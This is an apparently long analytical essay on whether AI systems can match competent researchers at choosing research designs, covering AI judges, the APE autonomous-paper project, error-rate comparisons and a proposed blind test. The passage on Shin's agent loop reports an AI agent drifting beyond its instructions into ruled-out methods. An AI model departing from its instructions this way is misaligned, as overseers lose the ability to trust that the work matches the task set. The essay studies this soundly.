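Builders of large tests will want to use AI judges, which can read thousands of pairs for the price of one expert's afternoon, but they first need to know whether the judges agree with experts. On the 92 pairs in TASTE, the best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were statistically indistinguishable from chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the test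 did not include the newest models.

Two of the causes are easy to fix. Swapping the order of the proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so a judge should see every pair in both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs.

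AI judges may also prefer AI writing, which would inflate a model's win rate. TASTE cannot reveal this preference because AI wrote all its proposals. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues could check for it using 32 one-page plans for eight physics and astronomy projects, written by researchers and by three AI models from mid-2025. Human reviewers rated the AI plans no worse than the human ones, but AI reviewers systematically favoured the AI plans. The AI judges that ranked human teams last in Grundl's study may have had the same preference.

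The most careful attempt to rule this out compared peer reviews instead of proposals. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 unpublished papers for which well-paid experts had already written 134 reviews. The judge was GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, and a review won only if the judge preferred it whichever review came first. The AI review won 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge was favoring that style, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

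In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), three former journal editors each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing who had written them. They broadly agreed with the AI judge, preferring the AI review in the large majority of cases. This is good evidence that AI can find and explain faults in a study, but weaker evidence that it can rank two designs, because a reviewer can list every weakness of both and still misjudge which weakness is fatal.

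Two projects have compared AI judgements with verdicts on finished social science papers. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, set out to have GPT-5 Pro evaluate 59 papers that human experts had already assessed for The Unjournal, which pays for and publishes evaluations. The model rates the strength of evidence, the methods and other qualities on the same scales as the experts. Its training data may have included the published evaluations, so the next phase uses papers whose evaluations are not yet public. In later results, the AI reviews missed some of the experts' criticisms, included generic ones, and gave ratings that clustered towards the middle of the scale.

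Reinstein and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pataranutaporn and co-authors, in which four AI models, all long since superseded, refereed 1,220 papers from 110 economics journals. The models' ratings broadly followed the journals' rankings. This is weak evidence that they can judge a design, because journals also choose papers for their topics and writing. In a separate test with 330 papers, the models favoured authors from elite institutions, and prominent men over prominent women. A blind ranking avoids this bias by removing the names.

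None of these comparisons has a true answer to check the judges against. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models in biology, where an experiment can provide one. The models were given a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell, along with up to 16 results from related experiments. They had to state the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol would give the supported one the higher probability about 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 about 75%. But the models' probabilities were no more accurate than answering 50% every time, measured by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

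An AI judge is therefore probably more useful for choosing between two designs than for estimating the probability that one of them is sound. Igoe and colleagues greatly improved a smaller open model's probability estimates by training it on thousands of hypotheses with known results. Research designs in political science offer few known results to train on, although questions that randomised trials have since answered could supply some.

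Before relying on an AI judge, a test builder can have it grade a sample of pairs that several experts have already judged. If the judge agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with each other, it can grade the remaining pairs, with occasional checks. The sample should include designs with hidden flaws, because an AI judge and a hurried expert may agree only because both missed the same flaw. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides material for this kind of check. It contains 1,099 real research proposals, labeled for methodological soundness based on reviewers' comments. Experts also judged 327 of them from the proposal alone.

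Proposals can also be scored without judges. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has models write proposals based on research communities' literature up to 2025, then scores how closely the proposals match what those communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, six models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. This method rewards predicting what researchers will do, whether or not they choose well. A model would lose marks for proposing a better natural experiment than anyone published that year.

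## Checking complete studies produced by AI

A finished study gives readers more to check than a proposal does. Suppose an AI analyst proposes to compare applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for a place on a course. From the proposal alone, a grader can only judge whether the idea sounds convincing. To finish the study, the analyst needs the applicants' scores, which may not be public. If it gets them, readers can plot the scores, and an odd cluster just above the cutoff would suggest that caseworkers had adjusted some of them. Readers can also run the code to check that it produces the number in the abstract.

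But a finished study can go wrong for reasons unrelated to its design. If the code subtracts the wrong column, even a sound comparison will give a wrong result, and a count of flawed papers will include that study. This makes it harder to interpret the results of the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), a very large experiment with complete AI studies. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched APE at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. Its AI agents evaluate public policies from start to finish, and by mid-April 2026 they had written 1,000 papers.

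### How APE writes a paper

The Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes a pipeline that runs on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Eleven other models from seven providers rank ideas, review drafts, audit code and judge the results. The steps are roughly these:

1. The agent generates policy questions and ways to answer them, and other models rank the ideas.
2. It downloads data from public sources, such as government statistics and surveys. If the data are unavailable, it switches to another question, because the rules forbid made-up data.
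3. It saves a research plan before starting the analysis. According to SourcePulse's *ape-papers by SocialCatalystLab*, timestamps in the project's public repository confirm the order.
4. It writes and runs the analysis, mostly in the language R, and drafts the paper.
5. Other models review the draft as an adviser and a journal referee would, and separately check any theory, the figures and tables, and the prose. The agent then revises the paper.
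6. The project scans the code for fabricated data and reruns it. A paper that fails receives "virtual losses", which lower its rank in a tournament against published papers.

The saved plan helps only if somebody checks the paper against it. The rerun tests whether the code works and whether its output matches the paper, according to a catalogue entry also called *Project APE* (2026). Neither safeguard catches a bad choice of comparison in the study itself. Code that compares a region with the wrong neighbour still runs and returns the same wrong number each time.

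Letting the agent switch questions helps APE keep producing papers, but it makes APE a weaker test of design because the agent can drop any question whose data are hard to find. *HLER* (2026), which describes a competing system that keeps a person involved, also lists "hallucinated hypotheses" and limited feasibility checks as problems for APE. These problems are probably not unique to APE, since the coding agents in the International Health Economics Association's webinar do much the same work.

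### The tournament

The tournament includes 43 published papers from 2025 and 2026, nine from the *American Economic Review* and 34 from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model. The project chose a judge from a different company than Claude's so that the judge would not favour its own writing. It compares each pair of papers in both orders on identification strategy, novelty, policy relevance, execution and scope.

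*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes the judge's instructions in more detail. They reward openness about limitations and credible designs, even when the study finds no effect. They penalise weak identification, thin robustness checks and failed placebo tests. A paper that reports a failed placebo test might therefore lose to one whose agent never ran the test.

A rating system called TrueSkill turns the match results into an estimate of each paper's quality, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The project ranks papers by a cautious score:

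score = μ − 3σ

A paper with μ = 25 and σ = 2 scores 19, while a new paper with the same μ but σ = 6 scores 7. A couple of lucky wins therefore can't put a paper at the top.

In April 2026, human papers won 82.9% of head-to-head matches, according to Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*. Zampa collected the ratings on 13 April and found an average cautious score of 27.8 for the human papers and 12.3 for the AI papers. The averages on the Elo scale, which chess players also use, were 1743 and 1263. Elo ratings translate into a probability of winning:

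P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A) / 400))

A gap of 480 points means an average human paper should beat an average AI paper about 94% of the time. The actual figure may have been lower because the stronger AI papers were matched against human ones more often. The project was running about 50 matches a day, so the standings have probably changed since then.

In February, the project's home page listed a win rate of 3.5% for the AI papers. The judge then was a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better papers.

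Most competent economists' working papers would probably also lose to articles from these two journals, so losing most of these matches does not establish that AI is worse at design than a competent researcher. Zampa suggests adding unpublished and rejected human papers, which would make the comparison much more informative. The AI judge may also have favoured the AI papers, if it prefers AI writing, or the human papers, if its training data included early drafts of them.

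### Where the AI papers fell short

Li tried to separate the quality of the ideas from that of the execution, using 912 of the AI papers and 41 of the human ones. A language model condensed each abstract and introduction into a paragraph, and two other models estimated how publishable the idea was. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read each whole paper and scored its execution out of 5 on six criteria.

The gap between human and AI papers was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li therefore attributes 71% of the total gap to ideas (2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90)). This is probably the experiment behind the *Economist*'s statement that AI and published papers differ mostly in ideas.

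The split is less useful for judging research design, because design appears on both sides of it. Each condensed idea includes the identification strategy, and identification is also one of the six execution scores:

| Criterion | AI papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification strategy | 3.69 | 4.41 |
| Econometric methods | 3.71 | 4.24 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Data quality | 4.03 | 4.85 |
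| Mechanism and external validity | 3.32 | 4.20 |
| Writing | 4.58 | 4.88 |

The AI papers did about as well as the human ones on robustness checks, which an agent can run from a standard list. They did much worse at explaining why an effect arises and whether it would arise elsewhere. They also did clearly worse on identification, but the rubric adapts to the method each paper uses, so it mostly measures how well the paper carries out and defends that method. A careful difference-in-differences study could score well even if an instrumental variable would have answered the question better.

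The idea scores probably overrate the human papers. The two models were trained mainly on publication decisions in management and organisational research, with labels based on journal prestige. One of them put 73% of the human papers in the top category, which is meant for work suited to journals such as the *American Economic Review*. But 32 of the 41 papers came from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, which is one category lower on the same scale.

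### A strong preference for difference-in-differences

For *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham looked at 592 APE papers in March 2026. By the papers' own descriptions, 64.2% used difference-in-differences or an event study. The comparison figure for human work, from National Bureau of Economic Research papers, is 35%, but the gap is probably wider because that figure includes papers that mention the method without relying on it. Regression discontinuity was used in 20% of the APE papers.

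Li's classification puts both groups on the same footing by asking for each paper's main design:

| Main design | 912 AI papers | 41 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 74% | 24% |
| Regression discontinuity | 11% | 15% |
| Instrumental variable | 5% | 17% |
| Randomised trial | 0.2% | 10% |
| Several designs | 6% | 20% |
| Descriptive analysis | 2% | 10% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham thinks that AI systems favour the method because it looks like a recipe, and he doubts that they exercise the judgement it requires.

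His doubt is reasonable, but the preference for one method has other possible causes. APE's agents search for policy changes, which Li points out already favours difference-in-differences. The agents also have to use public data, often yearly figures for states or regions, which suit before-and-after comparisons. Other methods are harder to use, because applicants' individual scores are often confidential and an agent with only a data connection can't run a trial. In February, the person starting a run also answered setup questions, including which identification method to use, so some of the preference may have come from people. Economists working under the same restrictions would make a better comparison than authors who could spend years negotiating for tax records.

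Thinking first of difference-in-differences may also limit what the agents study. Li argues that a system with this habit will mostly ask about policies with a clear start date and overlook questions that need an instrument or an experiment. If so, the agents' weakness in design explains some of their weakness in ideas.

### Crowded and empty fields

Zampa used the tournament to test whether AI agents do better when many researchers have already worked on similar topics. Software converted each paper's abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It did the same for about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000, and then measured how crowded the area around each paper was:

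literature support = average, over the 100 nearest abstracts, of exp((similarity − 1) / 0.1)

Identical abstracts have a similarity of 1. An abstract with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.37 to the average, and one with 0.7 contributes only 0.05, so the score depends mostly on very similar abstracts.

The sample had 981 AI papers and 41 human papers. The main analysis excluded 53 of the AI papers because they had no recorded matches, leaving 928. Among the AI papers, one standard deviation more support was associated with an Elo rating 45 points higher (95% interval 6.9 to 83.1). Among the human papers, the difference was 11 points (95% interval −34.3 to 56.0).

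An advantage of 45 Elo points would raise a paper's chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to 56%. That advantage is small, less than a tenth of the average gap between AI and human papers. It is also uncertain whether the size of the literature affects AI and people differently. The *Economist* says that people "performed at the same level" whatever the size of the literature, but the sample had only 41 human papers, and the data are compatible with a 45-point effect for people too. Zampa tested the difference between the groups directly and found it statistically significant on the cautious TrueSkill score but not on Elo.

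One possible explanation for the result is that agents mostly adapt designs that other researchers have already used, and a crowded field offers more of them to copy. Crowded fields might also have better public data, or the judge might find familiar topics more convincing. Zampa acknowledges the problem with the judge and suggests that people grade the papers too.

### Severe errors in 842 of 1,000 papers

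Yanagizawa-Drott and a colleague, Olaf Willner, later ran an AI verifier on 1,000 APE papers. According to the *Economist* report that Cowen quotes, all of them contained errors and 842 had at least one severe error. Some of the severe errors invalidated the paper's main result.

This number is surprisingly high for papers that had been through several rounds of AI review. Either the reviewers missed severe errors in most of the papers, or the verifier overcounted severe errors. Economists could find out which by checking a sample of its verdicts.

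The 84% is also a poor guide to what a current model would achieve, because the papers are fairly old by the standards of the field. APE had written its first 1,000 by mid-April, and if the verifier checked those, much stronger models have since replaced the ones that wrote them. By October, *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) was describing AI tools as "shockingly good" at much of what economists do.

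For a rough comparison with human researchers, the *Economist* worked with Refine, a firm that sells an AI tool for checking research. Refine randomly picked 100 papers from those accepted by the five leading economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person then checked further for serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The other issues concerned interpretation or mismatches between tables and text. With 100 papers, sampling error alone means the true rate of papers with grave errors could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

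### Why the 84% and the 10% are not comparable

The *Economist* says that the two exercises are "not directly comparable". The most obvious reason is that they used different checkers and set separate thresholds for a serious error. The threshold matters a lot. According to *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026), Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, said in March that the tool was finding problems in at least a third of papers already refereed at top journals. Schwartz and colleagues' workflow flagged discrepancies in 78% of published articles from similar journals. The error rate for work of this standard is therefore 10%, at least a third or 78%, depending on what counts as an error.

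Some definitions of an error would exclude design flaws. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, counts only those that can be objectively verified. This would include an error in a formula but might not include an implausible assumption of parallel trends.

False alarms are another problem. If a share p of the papers truly contain a severe error, a checker will flag this share:

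share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here s is the chance that the verifier flags a paper with a severe error, and f is the chance that it flags a paper without one. Suppose p, the share of papers with a severe error, is 30% for both AI and human papers. A verifier with s = 0.9 and f = 0.82 would flag 84% of papers. A verifier would have an f that high if it made 42 comments per paper and wrongly called 4% of them severe (1 − 0.96^42 = 0.82). A stricter checker, with a person who throws out doubtful cases, might have s = 0.3 and f = 0.01, and would flag 10%. The same error rate could therefore produce flag rates of both 84% and 10%.

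These values of s and f are invented, because nobody has published the real ones for either exercise. The pass rate can depend heavily on the checker. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a related benchmark, examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that a second AI judge passed twice as many submissions as the official one. It also used software to try to trace each reported number to its source. Most of the claims that the software couldn't certify turned out to be traceable, so a failure to verify a number was not good evidence that the number was wrong.

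Checkers also miss real errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems in the spring and early summer. Refine caught 57 errors, and the best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Pooling every system's output brought the total to 93, which suggests that several checkers together do much better than any one alone. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. One was a deleted statement that the paper reported every measure, and a gap like that could hide p-hacking.

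If the *Economist*'s exercise caught 57% of grave errors, a true rate of about 18% would appear as 10%. This is only a rough guide, because Litvak used psychology papers, and the errors he inserted may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. He also did not measure false alarms, so his results give an estimate of s but not of f.

The papers were also selected differently. The journal articles had passed peer review and usually gone through several revisions, and the journals had rejected most of the competing submissions. The APE papers had only AI reviewers. Several of the five journals were also already trying Refine by March, and Litvak notes its later partnership with the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society, which publish two of them. Some authors may therefore have corrected the errors that Refine is good at finding before the *Economist*'s exercise began,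 which would have tilted the comparison further.

AI papers probably contain severe errors more often than articles in the leading journals, because the articles received much more scrutiny. The size of the difference is unknown, and ordinary working papers would be a fairer comparison. The simplest improvement would be to mix the AI and human papers, remove the authors' names, run the same checker on all of them and have economists confirm any severe errors it reports.

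### Which errors are faults of design

Even a perfectly measured error rate would not say much about the claim that AI cannot choose a research design, because most kinds of error are irrelevant to it. In the training-course study, the faults could look like this:

| Type of fault | Example | Does it bear on the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The treated region set up its course because a factory had closed | Yes |
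| Data | The neighbouring region's employment figures leave out part-time workers | Only if the design depended on the missing figures |
| Code | The program subtracts one region's figures from another's by accident | No |
| Interpretation | The paper presents a 3-point effect in one region as the effect nationwide | No |

Any of these could be severe, and the figure of 842 covers all of them together. The share of APE papers with a serious design fault could in principle be anywhere from zero to 84%.

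A single study can have flaws in both its design and its code, as a published paper on innovation clusters does. The paper estimates how the size of a city's cluster affects patenting, using patenting by the same firms in other cities as an instrument. *Can AI do replications?* compares how GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Refine handled its known flaws. In the design, a firm-wide change, such as a new research budget, could raise patenting in all of a firm's cities at once, which would violate the exclusion restriction. The code calculates changes over time without first sorting the data by city, so it can subtract one city's figure from another's. All three systems caught the sorting mistake, and both GPT models questioned the exclusion restriction. The sorting mistake alone made the estimate meaningless, but it isn't evidence of how well the researchers can choose an instrument.

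Reporting mistakes may account for many of the severe errors in AI papers. *Beyond fabrication* found that unsupported numbers in agents' papers were usually real results that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. An APE agent might, for instance, report the effect on part-time employment as the effect on all employment. This would invalidate the headline result, but a reader with access to the output could correct it in a minute without changing the study's design.

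It is unclear whether AI checkers find design faults as easily as other faults. In Litvak's test, Refine was among the best systems on methodological design, statistical errors and internal consistency, but among the weakest on causal inference. If the verifier was also weak on causal inference, the count would understate faulty identification strategies. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave several AI systems four published theory papers with known errors. The systems made it easier to check a suspected flaw, but they could not reliably replace the person who first suspected it. Those papers contain mathematical arguments rather than research designs, but a reviewer of the training-course study would have much the same difficulty suspecting the flaw, because nothing in the paper would mention the factory.

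Economists could sort the errors by rereading a random sample of 100 of the 842 papers. For each one, they would decide whether the main result would still hold if someone fixed the code and text but kept the design. They could then estimate the share of papers with a fatal design flaw to within about 10 percentage points.

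## Planning a test that could settle the question

Blind grading shows which design experts prefer, and a trial can show which one gives the right answer. No existing test has done both. SnyderBench's graders never found out whether the designs they liked would work, and the AI analyst that worked on LaLonde's data had almost no design choices to make. A test that could settle the claim would collect designs from people and AI for questions that nobody has answered yet, have experts grade the designs blind, and then wait for the answers.

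### Questions without answers yet

Researchers often register a randomised trial years before they publish its results. Suppose a ministry is drawing lots for places on a training course in a dozen towns and will report in 2028. Until then, researchers and AI analysts could each design an observational study of the same course, using records from towns that have no lottery. Everyone would aim at the trial's estimand, deposit one design with a registry, and only then receive the employment figures. No model could have memorised the answer. When the trial reports, the smaller error wins:

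error = |estimate from the registered design − estimate from the trial|

As LaLonde's data showed, the records have to cover people much like those in the lottery.

The trial's result is also only an estimate. Suppose the course truly raises employment by 3 points, and the model's design gives an estimate of 3 while the researcher's gives 5. The trial will wrongly favour the researcher whenever its own estimate is above 4. The chance of this is 25% if the trial's standard error is 1.5 points and 2% if it is 0.5, so a small trial is an unreliable way to decide between the two designs.

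Scheduled data releases are much easier to find than unpublished trials. Participants could deposit their code before a statistics office publishes new employment records, and the organisers could run it on the day of release. The records might show an unusual cluster of scores just above the cutoff, or two regions diverging before the course began, and either would expose a bad design. But the records don't contain the true effect, so a design that passes these checks could still be wrong.

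### The same job for people and AI

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a template for the human side of the test. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. METR randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. A test of research design could collect each person's best design after two, four and eight hours, to see whether people catch up with the model when they have longer to think.

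An AI analyst could draft hundreds of designs in eight hours, so the organisers should cap its spending as well as its time. They should also accept only one design from each participant, because the test is partly meant to measure how well the AI chooses among its own drafts.

The planners also have to decide whether the human researchers may use AI. The trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues suggests that researchers who asked a model for advice might submit the model's design as their own. The main human group should therefore work without AI until they have registered a design. If the budget allows, a second group with AI would be worth adding to test whether a person still improves on the model's work.

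Coding skill can also distort the result. To prevent this, the same coding agent could implement every registered design, as in TasteVal. Participants would have to specify their samples and variables in detail, because the agent would otherwise fill the gaps with its own choices.

### Grading without clues

The order and filenames of items can reveal the answers in a blind comparison. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, audited their own pilot, in which three experts had picked the better item in 250 pairs from fields such as books, brands and technology. The preferred item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have seemed to have expert judgment. A word in the filenames revealed 91.2% of the answers. Shuffling the order fixed the first problem, but the five AI models they tested still got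 every pair right outside the visual category. Those pairs were too easy to show any difference between the models.

For research designs, the organisers should shuffle the order within every pair and have someone rewrite all the designs to one template and length. They should also ask graders to guess which design came from the AI. If graders guess right much more than half the time, the grading was not really blind. The organisers can then check whether the graders who guessed correctly voted differently. Easy pairs are a problem mainly when the organisers use pairs with known verdicts to screen AI judges, since a judge that passes on obvious cases may still fail on close ones.

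### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the model's true win rate is 60%, and the organisers want an 80% chance of telling this apart from 50% at the 5% significance level. They need

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success.

The 194 comparisons have to be independent. If they come in batches of m, with a correlation of ρ within each batch, the organisers must apply the same correction as for correlated AI runs and multiply the total by the design effect:

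design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each model writes 15 proposals, as in SnyderBench, and the within-model correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, and the total rises to about 737. That would take 50 models. This calculation is the right one for a conclusion about AI models in general, because one strong model can win most of its 15 comparisons and make the whole group look good.

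For a claim about a single named model, the batches to worry about are the questions. A question with an obvious natural experiment may suit the model every time it comes up. Using the same correlation of 0.2, and eight hours for each human design, the test would need:

| Comparisons per question | Questions | Human designs | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 | 1,552 |
| 3 | 91 | 273 | 2,184 |
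| 5 | 70 | 350 | 2,800 |
| 15 | 50 | 750 | 6,000 |

The test needs at least 39 questions, however many people work on each (194 × 0.2 = 38.8). Unpublished trials on suitable subjects are scarce, so three or five comparisons per question may be the practical choice. The table assumes a new human design for every comparison. Reusing a design adds another source of correlation, which is why Baig and colleagues limited each proposal in TASTE to ten appearances.

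*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. At that rate, 1,552 hours would cost roughly half a million. Giving each researcher a 40-hour week instead of a day would raise the cost to about $2.4 million, though economists may charge less than the machine-learning specialists in the post's estimate.

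The comparison with trial results needs a larger sample than the grading does. If the trials give the wrong winner in a quarter of pairs, a model that has the better design 60% of the time will appear to win only 55% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). Telling 55% from 50% takes about 783 comparisons. A test with 194 comparisons could show whose designs experts find more credible, but it would give only a rough idea of whose designs were better unless the trials were large.

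### Which results would refute the claim

The claim is that AI cannot match a competent researcher, so the test must be able to show that a model is as good as one. A test that required a win rate significantly above 50% would almost always fail a model that was exactly as good as the researchers. The organisers therefore need to decide in advance how far below 50% a model's win rate can be while still counting as a match. A researcher who wins 40% of comparisons with colleagues is below average but probably still competent, so 40% is a reasonable threshold. Comparing the human designs with each other would show whether it is too strict or too lenient. Showing that an equally good model's win rate is above 40% takes about as many comparisons as distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50%.

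With 194 independent comparisons, the rule would be:

- If the model wins 92 or more (47%), the whole 95% interval lies above 40%, and the claim is false for that model.
- If it wins 64 or fewer (33%), the whole interval lies below 40%, and the claim holds.
- Anything from 65 to 91 wins leaves the question open.

The trials can then change what the graders' verdict means:

| Graders' verdict on the model | Model's errors against the trials | Conclusion |
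|---|---|---|
| Matches the researchers | No larger | The claim is false for this model |
| Matches the researchers | Larger | The model writes designs that experts believe and shouldn't |
| Loses to them | No larger | The claim holds as worded, but the graders may be rejecting good designs |
| Loses to them | Larger | The claim holds |

The most worrying outcome for anyone who plans to use AI designs would be a model that scores well with graders but poorly against the trial results, because expert review would not protect them. That outcome would also cast doubt on every earlier test that relied on graders alone.

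### Recording the search

An AI analyst can register one design and still have reached it by trying hundreds on older data. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, tested a way to keep such a search in check. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gave an AI agent four files:

1. Written instructions that state the goal, the rules and the number of attempts.
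2. A scoring program that the agent may not change.
3. One script, the only file that the agent may edit to improve the score.
4. A log of every attempt, including failures.

The agent edits the script, runs the scoring program, records the result and keeps the change only if the score improves. When the attempts run out, the researcher scores the final script once on data the agent never had access to.

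The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat. One method can beat it by dropping some forecasters and moving the weights of the rest towards equality, but nobody knew how to choose its two settings in real time. Shin asked the agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, to find a rule for choosing them. The score was the root mean squared error, √(average of (forecast − actual growth)²). Three separate runs made 661 attempts in total, and Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs had finished.

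| Method | Error during the search | Compared with the simple average | Error on unseen data | Compared with the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.504 | | 2.979 | |
| Run 1 | 1.291 | −14% | 2.816 | −5% |
| Run 2 | 0.767 | −49% | 2.417 | −19% |
| Run 3 | 1.216 | −19% | 3.244 | +9% |

Every run lost most or all of its advantage on the unseen data. Run 3, which had looked better than Run 1 during the search, ended up worse than the average it was supposed to beat. The two runs that still beat the average did not do so by a statistically significant margin, since 36 quarters is a short period that includes the pandemic. Leaving out 2020 makes those two runs look better and Run 3 look worse.

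The log also shows the agent drifting from its instructions, which ruled out combining the method with others but encouraged combining earlier near misses if the agent ran out of ideas. Runs 1 and 2 moved on to quite different methods, while Run 3, the one that failed, stayed closest to the original task. Such drift may be welcome in forecasting, but in a causal study it could replace the effect on all jobseekers with the effect on people near a cutoff, and the score would not reveal the change.

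Shin warns that data kept out of the agent's folder may still have been in its training data. Opus 4.6 came out in 2026, so its training data could have included most of the growth figures it was supposed to forecast without seeing them. Testing the agent on an unpublished trial would remove that doubt.

A causal study has no ready-made score for an agent to improve, because nobody knows the true effect. The scoring program could instead measure how well a comparison region predicts the treated region's employment in the years before the course began. The test would withhold all figures from after that point and save the last year before the course for a single final check. If an agent finds a close match only because it tried 200 regions, the match will probably be poor in that final year. The check still wouldn't reveal that a factory closed just before the course began, so the graders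 and the trial remain necessary.

### Would the result carry over to other research?

A result from such a test should apply best to other fields that depend on natural experiments, such as epidemiology and education research. AI research, the source of most comparable measurements, differs because researchers can usually create the variation they need by running another experiment.

TasteVal covers only that kind of work. It defines research taste as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but it gives the model the problem and tests only the other two skills. A model keeps designing experiments until it has used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of clock time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the eight tasks and compared 20 models with the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ahead and cost about a thirtieth as much per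 run as the average expert. Hall and Myers, who cite the result, call AI research a "much cleaner" field than the study of politics. Eight tasks are also a small sample, even for AI research.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, looks at public models on work relevant to AI research. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model completes about half the time. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing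 an evaluation is fairly close to designing a study, since both require thinking of ways a result could mislead. To interpret the result on evaluation design, one would want to know how many evaluations designed by people in the same time the staff would have judged useful.

OpenAI measures its agents on real work instead. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a 79% success rate at checking training runs but only 25% at writing complex code for running finished models. In all these tasks, somebody had already decided what to investigate. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers chose to hand over. If researchers kept the tasks that needed the most judgement,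 46% overstates what the agents could do with a researcher's whole workload, and if they handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the rise since March understates the progress.

The nearest equivalent in another science may be the biology benchmark described in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*. Each problem includes a messy dataset, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. The model must choose the analysis and revise it when early checks fail.

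Progress in one of these areas poorly predicts progress in another. The three measures that had sped up in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. In the LessWrong discussion of TASTE, a member of Baig's team doubted that training a model to do well on one hard-to-check research benchmark would improve it much on others, reasoning that models would already be much stronger if this were easy.

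Running the same models on all these tests would show how strongly the skills are correlated. Opus 5.5 currently leads TasteVal, Fable 5 leads TASTE, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the best designer on SnyderBench, but the tests covered different sets of models at different dates. The comparison should use models released within a few months of each other, because newer models are better at nearly everything, and a set that stretched from GPT-4 to today's models would make even unrelated skills appear correlated.

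### Putting a date on "not yet"

Forecasters can underestimate AI progress even when they expect it to be rapid. On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's software time horizon for the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median guess to 24 to allow for faster progress. By 5 March, METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

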